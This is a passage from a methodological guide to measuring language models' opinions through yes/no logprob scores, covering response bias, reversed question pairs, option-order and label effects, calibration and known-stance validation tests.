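| GPT-4o | −0.02 |

Four of the five models lean toward "yes" on this measure. Some may have treated "disagree" as "agree", which would also produce "yes" to both questions. The neutral question always listed the first-side option first, which may also have contributed to the original result. A preference for the first option would have inflated that side's count, and the later fall in the count would then look like a tendency to answer "no".

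The evidence from logprobs is also mixed. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), half base models and half their instruction-tuned versions. The study used factual questions with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. One set tested general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. The other described a situation in one sentence and asked about it. For each question, the study added up the probabilities of the forms of "yes" and, separately, the forms of "no", and recorded the larger total as the answer. It defined bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers.

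When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the general-knowledge set, but three leaned toward "no" on the set with situations. A researcher therefore can't apply a yes/no bias measured on one set of questions to another. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed the direction for some families and reduced the bias for all but MPT. Instruction-tuned models were on average 0.04 to 0.17 less biased than their base versions.

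Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found a more uniform bias toward "no". They collected 1.1 million generated replies from eight models, which judged the behaviour in up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. Each question had two wordings with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right". When the models had to begin with "yes" or "no", all 48 combinations of model and language favoured "no". The average was −0.22 on the scale used here (the paper halves the difference and reports −0.11), and individual models' averages ranged from about −0.10 to −0.38.

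The particular combination of model and language accounted for 56% of the variation in the size of this pull. The pull was also larger for stories about acceptable behaviour than for stories about clear violations. $b$ therefore varies even within one model, so a researcher cannot remove it by subtracting the same value from every item.

### Separating the word from its position

If the instruction always lists "yes" before "no", a reversed pair still cannot show whether a model prefers the word "no" or the last option. Huang and colleagues cite *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, for the earlier finding that the labels and order of the options bias models' survey answers.

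The solution is to ask both questions in both orders, which takes four prompts per issue. Let $b_{\text{yes first}}$ and $b_{\text{no first}}$ be the response bias under each order. A pull toward the word "yes" has the same sign in both, but a pull toward the first position changes sign:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

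Suppose the invented model has a $b$ of −0.20 when "yes" is listed first. When "no" is listed first, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.66 for "Ban cars?" and 0.26 for "Allow cars?", so $b$ is −0.08 and $z$ is again +0.40. The word term is −0.14 and the position term is −0.06. Most of the bias is toward "no", and the rest is toward whichever option comes last.

Huang applied this design to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, and sampled 1.35 million answers at a temperature of 1. The questions came from 20 moral dilemmas in which one option does harm or breaks a rule for a greater benefit. The main analysis uses the 18 dilemmas that all models answered. The two wordings differed only in asking "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE".

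Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a bias $b$ of −0.91, of which the word contributed −0.70 and the position −0.21. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the word contributed −0.40 and the position −0.33. A bias as large as Sonnet 4.5's leaves on average at most 0.09 for the stance, so we would learn almost nothing about how it judged these dilemmas from a single yes/no question. The exact figure is uncertain because Huang's program could read only 81% of this configuration's yes/no answers.

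The direction of these biases also differs between models. Every sizable position effect in the Claude models favoured the last option, but both Gemini models favoured the first. Claude Sonnet 5 was biased toward the word "yes". Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, since there were only 18 dilemmas. But after a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one response bias larger than 0.05.

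Balancing the order does not remove every effect of the wording. Huang and colleagues also had models choose between two complete, lettered statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". The models favoured the statement that repeated the term in the question, by an average of 0.16 on the scale used here. Reversing the order of the statements does not remove this preference, but a reversed pair of questions cancels it, because each term appears in one of the two questions.

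### A preference for affirming

Balancing both the question and the order still leaves one ambiguity. In all four prompts, answering "yes" accepts what the question proposes and answering "no" rejects it. The word term $b$ therefore combines a preference for one of the words with verdict attachment, a preference for giving the affirmative verdict whatever word expresses it. If a model tends to affirm but avoids the word "yes", the two preferences can cancel and leave $b$ near zero. Adding more yes/no questions cannot separate the two preferences, because "yes" is affirmative in every such question.

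To break the link, the researcher replaces the words with neutral labels and varies which label stands for yes. Huang's prompts used instructions such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. With two questions, two assignments of the letters and two printed orders, each issue takes eight prompts. The table gives the probability of the letter that means yes in the invented example:

| Instruction | "Ban cars?" | "Allow cars?" |
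|---|---:|---:|
| A for yes or B for no | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| B for no or A for yes | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| B for yes or A for no | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| A for no or B for yes | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The affirmative letter is A in half of the prompts and B in the other half, it comes first in half of them, and it supports the ban in half of them. If the model had no preference for affirming, its average probability would be 0.50. Here it is 0.60, so verdict attachment is $2 \times 0.60 - 1 = +0.20$. The same eight numbers give the other effects:

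- The stance is the average for "Ban cars?" minus the average for "Allow cars?", or +0.40.
- The pull toward the letter A is the average when A means yes minus the average when B does, $0.65 - 0.55 = +0.10$.
- The position effect is the average when the affirmative letter comes first minus the average when it comes second, $0.57 - 0.63 = -0.06$.

The word term was −0.14 in the yes/no format. If the pulls add, this model has a pull of −0.34 toward the word "no", and verdict attachment offsets more than half of it.

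The yes/no and A/B formats can give very different results for the same model. In Huang's yes/no prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off had a word term of −0.03, with an interval from −0.13 to +0.07, so it would have passed a test for yes/no bias. With the letters A and B, its verdict attachment was +0.42 (0.27 to 0.58), the largest of any configuration. Its values were also positive with other labels, including numerals and plus and minus signs. Claude Sonnet 5 had verdict attachments of +0.26 and +0.32 in its two reasoning settings. Sonnet 4.5 had the largest yes/no bias of any model, but its verdict attachment was only +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

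We don't know that opposite pulls cancelled in Luna's yes/no answers. The letter format requires the model to translate its answer into a code, and the preference for affirming could arise at that step. In a second experiment, Huang found that the effect depends on the wording. When he rewrote the whole reversed question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with A and B, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals. Neither lower value was distinguishable from zero.

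Verdict attachment harms the stance estimate less than one would expect from these numbers. A constant preference for affirming raises $p_+$ and lowers $p_-$ by the same amount, so it cancels in $z$, just as a pull toward "yes" does. A researcher who only needs $z$ can often use the four yes/no prompts. Claiming that a model has no response bias, or explaining where a change in $b$ came from, requires the eight-prompt version.

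Nearly all of these results come from sampled answers. Huang also ran a small control with two open-weight models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Qwen3.6-35B, whose token probabilities he could read. The frequencies of their sampled answers closely matched those probabilities. Both models showed verdict attachment, +0.26 for Nemotron with the letters A and B and +0.29 for Qwen with Chinese labels. We should therefore expect the same biases in logprob scores, although two models are too few to tell how common they are.

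### What reasoning changes

Most logprob scores come from models that answer immediately, the condition in which Huang found the largest biases toward particular words and positions. When the models wrote a substantial chain of thought first, the yes/no bias moved toward zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5.

Reasoning did not remove every effect. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most intensive setting reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not measurably change the word effect. This configuration ran about two weeks after the others, so part of the difference may be due to changes in the service. In Luna, the overall yes/no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning levels, while verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Looking only at the yes/no bias would therefore suggest that reasoning had no effect on Luna's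 habits. GPT-5.4 mini's bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

The name of a setting is also a poor guide to how much the model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of calls, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5%. A study that compares answers with and without reasoning should report how many reasoning tokens the model produced.

### Subtracting an estimated bias

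Reversed pairs double the number of questions. An alternative is to estimate the bias once and remove it. The best-known method is content-free calibration, from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), Zhao and colleagues wanted to correct classifiers that favoured labels common in the training text or in the prompt's examples. They gave the model an input without content, read the probability of each label, and divided the probabilities for real inputs by these values. Accuracy rose considerably. Later methods estimated the bias from words typical of the subject, or from the average prediction over a batch of test questions.

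For a yes/no question, this is the neutral-prompt subtraction described earlier for whole replies, applied to log-odds. If $L(x)$ is the log-odds of "yes" for question $x$ and $x_0$ is the prompt with an empty placeholder in place of the question, then:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}(x) = L(x) - L(x_0)$$

Suppose the invented model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 after the placeholder, which is a log-odds of −0.85. The correction raises the yes-probability for "Ban cars?" from 0.60 to 0.78 and for "Allow cars?" from 0.20 to 0.37. The bias $b$ changes from −0.20 to +0.15, so the method has overcorrected. A researcher who asked only the first question would now report a stance of +0.56, which is 0.16 above the paired estimate of +0.40. Without the correction, the reported stance would have been +0.20, which is 0.20 below it. With both questions, $z$ only changes from 0.40 to 0.41, because an error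 in the correction pushes $p_+$ and $p_-$ in opposite directions.

Bhatt and Ivanova found overcorrection in real models. Their generic correction subtracts the logprobs of "yes" and "no" right after the beginning-of-text token, without a question. In three of the four combinations of question set and prompt, it reversed the direction of the average bias, and in one of these the reversed bias was about as large as the original. In the fourth combination, it removed only 56% of the average bias. When the prompt contained no examples, average accuracy fell by 13% and 6% on the two question sets. Evidently, what a model tends to write at the start of a document doesn't predict well how it answers questions.

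Their dataset-specific correction estimates the bias from the questions themselves. The researcher splits the questions into five parts, computes the average log-odds on four of them, and subtracts it from the log-odds in the remaining part:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i)$$

The paper defines the correction as a term $c$, equal to half the average log-odds, which is added to the "yes" score and subtracted from the "no" score. As printed, this would double the bias. The signs are probably reversed in the text, because the reported correction removed between 91% and 106% of the average bias, where more than 100% means a slight bias in the opposite direction. It also raised average accuracy by 1% to 7%.

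The method works because "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. If a model knows the "yes" facts and the "no" facts equally well, its knowledge adds positive log-odds to one half and equally large negative log-odds to the other. These cancel in the average, leaving only the habit. Even here, the assumption of equal knowledge is not exact. If a model is more certain that iguanas bask in the sun than that trolleys do not, some of its knowledge stays in the average, and the correction subtracts it along with the habit.

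Opinion questions give no such guarantee. Suppose the invented model also answers three other questions about city traffic, all worded so that "yes" means less room for cars:

| Question | Log-odds | After subtracting the average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ban private cars from centres? | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| Lower the speed limit? | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Raise parking fees? | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Build more bus lanes? | 1.60 | 0.60 |

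The average across the four questions is 1.00. The model favours every one of these measures, but subtracting the average makes it appear to oppose two of them, because the subtraction removes the opinion that the four questions share. Recomputing the average after an intervention and subtracting it also erases any change that affects all four questions equally. The researcher could keep the old average, but it may no longer match the response bias, which an intervention can change along with the stance.

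The question set has to include the reverse of each question. It is not enough for "yes" to support each side equally often, since the model may hold stronger opinions on one half of the questions. For the pair about cars, the log-odds of "yes" are 0.41 and −1.39, which average −0.49. Subtracting this average from the first value gives 0.90, the log-odds stance computed earlier. The dataset-specific correction, applied within each reversed pair, is therefore the same calculation as the log-odds version of $z$ and $b$.

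### When the two questions are not exact opposites

"Ban" and "allow" are not exact opposites. Someone who wants a congestion charge could sensibly answer "no" to both questions, because a charge falls between a ban and free access. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.30 on both questions for this reason, $z$ would be 0 and $b$ would be −0.40, and a researcher would mistake a moderate position for a habit of saying "no".

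Negating a question to get its opposite makes the answer ambiguous. A "no" to "Do you not agree?" can mean "I do not agree" or "That is wrong, I do agree", and languages differ in which meaning is usual. Huang and colleagues tested such questions in all six languages, with the rule that "yes" affirms the term under the negation, and $b$ changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations of model and language. The yes/no scores for the stories had a median correlation of 0.73 with those from plain questions. The correlation was 0.95 when models chose between lettered statements, so negation mostly changed how they used "yes" and "no".

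No single rule for reading the answers would have fixed this. When the researchers compared each reply's opening word with the sentence that followed it, the same rule fitted 99% of English replies to questions beginning "Don't you think", but only 22% of those to questions such as "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" Hasan and colleagues report that accuracy on logic questions with the same meaning differed by up to 64 percentage points, depending on how the questions expressed the negation. A reversed pair should therefore use an opposite verb, such as "allow", and avoid "not".

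Even with opposite verbs, a model might answer "no" to both questions because it holds a moderate position, but two of Huang's findings weaken this objection. First, a model with a moderate position should also reject both when letters replace the words, yet the pull toward "no" largely disappeared with arbitrary labels. Second, Huang compared Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both with reasoning off, which were close to undecided on nearly all of the dilemmas. Their word terms were −0.70 and −0.03, so being undecided does not by itself lead a model to say "no" twice.

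The choice of opposite still affects the numbers. When Huang rewrote the reversed questions completely, Luna's word term went from −0.03 to −0.29, but its average stance changed only from −0.16 to −0.11, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the stronger pull toward "no" also pushed the stance estimates toward zero, as expected from the limit on $z$ and $b$. Huang and colleagues found a similar dependence on wording with lettered statements, where changing the pair of terms made nearly as much difference as changing the model. The scores for the stories had a median correlation of 0.82 when the same model was given different terms, such as "wrong/right" and "oppose/support", and 0.72 when different models were given the same terms.

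A study of the car ban should therefore use several word pairs, such as "ban/allow", "oppose/support" and "wrong/right", and report how much $z$ varies among them. It should also use the same pairs in every condition. If "ban" is slightly stronger than "allow" and this shifts $z$ by 0.05 both before and after an intervention, the shift cancels when one value of $z$ is subtracted from the other. It would not cancel if the intervention changed how the two words relate. For example, a text about congestion charges could make "no" the natural answer to both questions, and $b$ would then become more negative because of what the model has read about traffic, not because of a habit.

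## Testing the scorer on stances already known

The reversed pair gives the invented model a stance estimate of +0.40 on the car ban, but we don't yet know whether this number would change if the stance did. Researchers can test this with known-stance prompts, which assign the model a stance. These prompts are a positive control, a condition in which the researcher knows an effect should appear. If the score misses an assigned stance, it may also miss the effect of a real intervention.

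The test takes little extra work because it reuses the study's own items and adds only a few system prompts. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) recommends using simple quality checks to filter out weak prompts and models before researchers commit serious resources.

### Assigning the stance

In the invented example, the researcher writes system prompts telling the model that it supports the ban, opposes it, or has no preference. The questions, answer tokens, chat template and option orders are the same as in the main study. A run without an instruction gives the baseline.

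| System prompt | "Yes" to "Ban cars?" | "No" to "Allow cars?" | Average | $z$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supports the ban | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| No instruction | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| No preference | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Opposes the ban | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.86 |

The average is the probability of the pro-ban side, and $z$ is twice the average minus one. A neutral instruction differs from no instruction, since an uninstructed model may well lean one way. A neutral instruction also doesn't have to produce an average of exactly 0.50. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* that a user with no preference between two phone case colours need not pick each one half the time.

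The instruction should assign the position to the model ("You support the ban"), because assigning it to the user ("I support the ban") tests sycophancy instead. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compares the two effects by measuring how far a model's environmental attitudes move after "You are a CFO" and after "I am a CFO".

The control should also state the position outright. Describing a person who would probably hold the position is a weaker control, because the description may contain little information about that person's answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested fourteen models that return a probability for every point on a rating scale. It gave each model eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, education and job, and compared the probabilities with the employees' real survey answers. Every model predicted individual answers worse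 than the answer frequencies of other respondents did. But a regression fitted to real people, using the same facts, improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%, so even a perfect readout could have detected little.

### Direction, order, separation and strength

The scores in the example have the expected direction and order. The supportive prompt raises the score, the opposing prompt lowers it below zero, and the neutral prompt gives a value in between.

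A single issue could pass by luck, so the researcher repeats the test on other issues and measures how well the score separates the two assigned stances. The usual statistic is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off for calling a reading "favourable" moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random reading under a favourable prompt is higher than a random reading under an opposed one, with ties counting half:

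$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_F\, n_O} \sum_{i=1}^{n_F} \sum_{j=1}^{n_O} \left[ \mathbb{1}(z_i^F > z_j^O) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}(z_i^F = z_j^O) \right]$$

Here $z_i^F$ are the $n_F$ favourable readings, $z_j^O$ are the $n_O$ opposed ones, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none, and 0 means perfect separation in the wrong direction. Suppose the invented model gives these stance estimates on five traffic issues:

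| Issue | Told to support | Told to oppose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ban private cars from centres | +0.90 | −0.86 |
| Lower the speed limit | +0.84 | −0.74 |
| Raise parking fees | +0.71 | −0.60 |
| Build more bus lanes | +0.35 | −0.31 |
| Remove street parking | −0.12 | +0.08 |

Of the 25 possible pairs of a favourable and an opposed reading, 24 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.96. The exception is the street parking pair, where the favourable reading scored lower than the opposed one. The AUC pools all the issues, so it can be high even when the scorer fails completely on one of them. The researcher should therefore also compare the two readings within each issue.

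The AUC also does not measure the size of the differences. It would be 1 even if every favourable reading were 0.41 and every opposed reading 0.40. The average gap between the two columns does measure size, and here it is 1.02 out of a possible 2. Researchers can also use this gap as a unit in later comparisons, stating the effect of an intervention as a fraction of the shift that a prompt produces.

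A scorer can easily tell outright support from outright opposition, but most interventions have smaller effects, so the researcher also varies the strength of the assigned stance. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) used unusually fine steps in *Belief Engine*. Their software stores a simulated debater's stance outside the language model, as a number from −1 to +1, and instructs the model to argue accordingly. To check that the text reflected this number, they set it to 21 positions, 0.1 apart, on each of ten propositions, such as "We should introduce compulsory voting". GPT-4o-mini wrote three responses for each position on each proposition, 630 in all. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, then scored each response without seeing the assigned number.

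After averaging the three scores at each position, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.959 between assigned and judged stance, with a mean absolute error of 0.144. The slope of the fitted line was 0.928, so the judged stances were slightly less extreme than the assigned ones. On the proposition "We should adopt atheism", the correlation was 0.934 but the slope was 0.849. A high correlation therefore does not show that the two scales match. The test was also somewhat coarser than its 21 positions suggest. The software translates the assigned number into one of ten descriptions of intensity, so neighbouring positions probably often shared an instruction, and no judge could have told those apart.

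A yes/no score is less suited to measuring how strongly a model favours a side. Someone mildly in favour of the ban should answer "yes", just as a strong supporter should. If the invented model gave the pro-ban side 0.93 when told it was slightly in favour and 0.96 when told it was strongly in favour, it would be following both instructions correctly. The score would then show which side the model took but hardly how strongly, and the researcher could not interpret the uninstructed 0.70 as milder support than 0.95.

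Models also have more trouble preserving mild positions than strong ones. *Stance Drift* (2026) measured how often models kept a stance that started at one of five levels, using logprobs in some runs and counted answers in others. GPT-5.4 preserved strong agreement with probability 0.996 and strong disagreement with 0.982, but plain agreement with only 0.147 and plain disagreement with 0.136. Choosing among the five levels at random would give 0.2. GPT-4.1 did much better on plain agreement (0.599) but only slightly better on plain disagreement (0.168). So if a score fails to distinguish mild from strong support, the cause may be how the model handles mild positions rather than the readout.

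### What a failure looks like

The table shows a pass and three kinds of failure, using the average probability of the pro-ban side:

| Result | Told to support | No instruction | Told to oppose | What to check first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Pass | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.07 | |
| Saturated | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.02 | Room above the baseline |
| Inverted | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.93 | Which answer counts as pro-ban |
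| Flat | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Whether the model took on the stance |

The uninstructed score is **saturated** when it is already so close to the top that an intervention in favour of the ban could hardly raise it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a model prompted to be extroverted scored 5.00 on a five-point personality scale in all ten runs, so a stronger prompt could not have raised the score. The same model scored 1.27 when prompted to be introverted.

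Converting the probabilities to log-odds helps a little because it stretches the ends of the scale. The two saturated values, 0.997 and 0.998, become 5.8 and 6.2. But these log-odds depend on the very small probability of the opposing answer, which a truncated list of logprobs may leave out. Asking a less one-sided question often works better.

The inverted row is an exact mirror image of the passing row, which suggests that the program counts the wrong answer as pro-ban. If it makes this mistake on only one question of the pair, the result looks flat. For example, counting "yes" as pro-ban for both "Ban cars?" and "Allow cars?" gives averages of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.47 for the supporting, uninstructed and opposing conditions. The researcher should therefore check each question separately before averaging.

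An inverted result may also mean that the researcher misjudged the prompt's effect. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) exposed a simulated population to messages of different kinds and measured its attitudes before and after. One message, labelled weakly positive in the design, lowered trust in an institution by 0.508 scale points and a rating of adequacy by 1.192. Messages of every kind tended to reinforce the simulated people's existing attitudes. At two of the three temperatures, even the strongly positive message lowered trust among those who began with little of it. Because a persuasive text can backfire, a direct instruction is the safer positive control.

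A **flat result** has more possible causes. The chat template may have dropped the system prompt, nearly all the probability may be on tokens outside the list, or a large response bias may limit how far $z$ can move. The researcher can detect these problems by printing the full prompt and checking coverage and $b$. If all three look fine, the model may have refused to take the stance.

Models often refuse to argue an assigned stance when the question has a settled answer. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, simulated campaigns in which one model had to argue for a claim and another against it. When the claim was that the MMR vaccine causes autism, 97% of the assigned supporter's messages argued that it does not. When the claim was that vaccination has substantially reduced childhood mortality, 58% of the assigned opponent's messages supported it. On three contested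 claims, including one about remote work and productivity, both sides followed their instructions in 76% to 100% of messages. A score that contradicts the assigned stance on vaccines may therefore be accurate.

A researcher can tell a refusal from a faulty score by asking for a written answer under the same system prompt and having someone read it. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, did this after telling GPT-4o which side to take on everyday controversies, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Two of the researchers labelled arguments covering all 50 topics, and every label matched the assigned stance. GPT-4.1 gave the same labels.

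The written answer has to come from a format similar to the yes/no readout's, because the format can change how well a prompt works. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), a writing assistant was instructed to favour one view of social media. Raters found that view in 86% of the full sentences it suggested, but in only 62% of its suggestions when the participant had already begun the sentence. A yes/no readout may be affected in a similar way if the researcher writes the opening of the reply, so the known-stance test has to use the same opening.

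### Controls that should stay still

A score that passes all four checks might still be responding to something other than stance. A favourable prompt might make the model say "yes" more often to everything, or the score might change with any strongly worded instruction. Other controls test for these possibilities.

**Factual reference items** are questions with settled answers, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is Marseille the capital of France?" Half have the answer "yes" and half "no". A capable model should answer nearly all of them correctly, so asking them without any instruction tests the token list, the template and the coding. The researcher then repeats them under the known-stance prompts. Suppose the invented model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.97 on the "yes" items and 0.03 on the "no" items. If the pro-ban prompt changes these to 0.99 and 0.35, it has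 made the model more inclined to say "yes". With only "yes" items, the same change would have looked like a slight improvement. Factual items reveal little about the middle of the scale because their probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1.

**Off-topic stances** should leave the score for the car ban at 0.70. The researcher might tell the model that it strongly supports electronic line calls in tennis, then ask it the questions about cars. The researcher has to decide in advance how large a shift is acceptable. *Calibrating the Instrument* used a tolerance of 0.5 scale points and compared a placebo message with a control condition in 120 simulated people. At the lowest temperature, the difference was −0.025. The study used the tolerance, rather than statistical significance, to decide whether the check had passed. This is sensible because a small study can easily find no significant effect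 even when the true effect is large.

Truly unrelated issues are surprisingly hard to find. Ren and colleagues changed one preference of a simulated user, such as the appetite for risk, and measured the probabilities for an apparently unrelated choice, such as a bright orange or a grey phone case. The choices shifted in every model they tested. They then added a sentence saying the user had no colour preference. Across five open-weight models and 477 test cases, the probability still shifted by more than 0.15 in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases. When they instead stated a preference for one option, the share fell to between 0% and 3.6%.

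These shifts were changes in what the models chose, and the probabilities reflected them correctly. A failed off-topic control can therefore mean that the model associates two issues the researcher thought were separate. The pro-ban instruction may well move opinions on cycling or climate policy, so the researcher needs several distant topics. Averaging the absolute shifts also helps, because a rise in one format then cannot cancel a fall in another. Ren and colleagues did this after computing the shift separately for each option order and label format. They also checked that the prompt still changed the choices it was supposed to change, since a model unaffected by any instruction would pass an off-topic control.

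**Paraphrased instructions** test whether the score depends on shared words. "You support banning private cars from city centres" repeats most of the question, so a model could answer "yes" just by matching words. The researcher can instead write, "You think downtown streets belong to pedestrians, cyclists and trams, and that motorists should leave their vehicles at the edge of town." If the average score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, it barely depends on the wording. If it falls to 0.72, the scorer passed the original test mostly because the instruction repeated the question's words.

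A researcher who tries ten versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the highest AUC will overstate how well the score works. The prompt should be chosen on one set of issues and tested on a separate, held-out set. Ren and colleagues used 162 cases to choose the prompt format for each model before running the 477 test cases. They then tested the result on 200 newly written questions.

### From text scorers to probability scores

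Belief Engine validates a model that judges written text. Nasim and Fay also used such a model to measure opinions in their simulation. They assigned each of 30 simulated people a starting attitude, in words such as "you are sceptical of this claim", and had a separate model score the opinions those people wrote. The scores matched the assigned attitudes with a correlation of 0.97 and a mean absolute error of 0.15. They had to assign attitudes because, in a pilot without them, every simulated person hedged and every opinion scored exactly zero, which made it impossible to test a scorer's accuracy.

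Nasim and Fay also kept testing the scorer during the study. Each batch of twenty opinions included two fixed anchor opinions whose stance they already knew. If the scorer misread the anchors, the program scored the batch again or marked it as missing. A single test at the start would not have caught a scorer that later failed on some batches.

Neither study compared its scores with human ratings, although Nasim and Fay had a second model rescore 320 opinions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93. Human ratings can reveal errors that two similar models share. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared a text scorer with human ratings of 100 messages about climate change. The scorer accurately identified strong agreement that humans cause climate change, but was noisier on sceptical messages. A yes/no score could also be noisier on one side of an issue,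 so testing it only on favourable prompts isn't enough.

The same test design, including the graded instructions and repeated anchors, can be used with logprobs. A study of the car ban could send the same two known-stance prompts and a few factual items as anchors with every batch of requests. If the scores on these anchors changed, the researcher would suspect a change in the service, the template or the program before suspecting a change in the model's opinion.

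Accuracy figures for text scorers do not carry over to yes/no scores. A text scorer reads a fixed passage whose stance a person can check. A yes/no score has no such passage, because it comes from the probabilities of the same model that adopts the stance. Researchers can test the score with anchors, which are prompts that tell the model to adopt a known stance. If an anchor's score changes after further training, the score may no longer measure the stance correctly, or the training may have changed how the model follows instructions. The model's written answers to the same prompts help to decide between these explanations.

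Few studies appear to have tested a logprob opinion score with the whole procedure. Ren and colleagues come closest, with assigned preferences, off-topic choices and held-out cases, but they study simulated users' choices rather than a model's position on public questions. Martorell and Bianchi tested their logprob mood ratings by pushing a model's internal activations toward, for example, happiness and checking whether its rating of its own happiness rose. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and mood.

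The same rating then failed a test of specificity. It was more closely associated with the internal measurement of the mood it was meant to measure than with those of the other three moods in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the internal measurement for interest and 0.10 with the one for happiness. A researcher who ran only the positive control would have concluded that the rating measured happiness.

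### Does following an instruction count as holding a view?

The known-stance test invites an objection from people who want to measure what a model believes. In steps, it runs:

1. A model told to support the ban gets a high score.
2. A model can follow that instruction without holding the view.
3. So the score can be high when the model does not hold the view.
4. A measure of belief that is high without the belief gives a false positive.

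By this argument, a good result in the known-stance test is evidence against the score, because it shows that a model role-playing a stance can get the same score as a model that holds it.

Step 1 describes a passing result, and step 2 is hard to deny. When the researcher deletes the instruction, the invented model's average drops from 0.95 back to 0.70, which we would not expect of a conviction. A more extreme case is a model told to pretend that the Moon is larger than the Earth. If it answers "yes" under this instruction but gives the correct sizes without it, its belief about the sizes has not changed. Steps 3 and 4 follow, so the objection succeeds against anyone who presents the score as a measure of belief.

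The narrower claim that the score measures a stance still holds. A stance always depends on stated conditions, and the instruction is one of them. With the instruction in place, the model does favour the ban, so 0.95 is the correct reading. Yang and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way. They write that their test does not validate the stance number as a model of human belief, and they leave belief change within the language model as a separate question.

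The known-stance test cannot show whether a score measures the model's beliefs or a role it is playing, because a score has to respond to an assigned role to pass. This is less of a concern for baseline measurements, which contain no instruction to pretend. It is more of a concern for interventions, because a document against the ban may prompt the model to answer as an opponent would, and training can teach a role as well as a view. The score would fall whether the model had changed its view or only adopted a role.

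A pass therefore supports only a limited claim that, with these items and this readout, the score follows the stance the model expresses, and the controls limit how much it follows other things. It does not show that the 0.70 score without instructions reflects a conviction, or that the model would act on it. Those claims need evidence from open answers and behaviour, including the tests researchers use to measure how deeply a model holds a belief after training on synthetic documents.

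The test is somewhat harder to pass by obedience alone if the researcher deletes the instruction before asking the questions. Martorell and Bianchi had models write replies under instructions such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible," removed the instruction, and took their internal measurements on the reply. In all 32 combinations of model and mood, the measurements were higher for replies written under the instruction to express more of the mood, and the difference was significant in 31. For the car ban, the model would write a paragraph under the supporting or opposing prompt. The researcher would then delete the prompt, keep the paragraph in the conversation, and ask the yes/no questions. If the scores still differed between the two conditions, the model could not be responding to the instruction itself, although it might only be staying consistent with what it had just written.

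## Comparing the score with what the model says outright

Without a known-stance prompt, the invented model gives the pro-ban side an average probability of 0.70. Since there is no assigned position to check this score against, the researcher can compare it with the answer the model gives when asked directly for its opinion.

### Four readouts of the same items

The researcher scores every item in four ways:

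- First token: the yes-probability from the yes/no question, as before.
- Sampled yes/no answer: the same prompt, but the program generates replies and counts them.
- Free text: the prompt drops the answer instruction and asks for the model's view in its own words. A judge, usually another language model, then classifies each reply.
- Stated number: the model rates its agreement with a statement from 0 to 100.

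The model version, system prompt and reasoning setting stay the same throughout, and each answer comes from a fresh conversation, so that an earlier answer cannot influence a later one. All four readouts use both wordings of the reversed pair. In the invented example, with 200 sampled yes/no answers and 100 free-text replies per wording, the results might be:

| Readout | Pro-ban side, "Ban cars?" | Pro-ban side, "Allow cars?" | Average |
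|---|---:|---:|---:|
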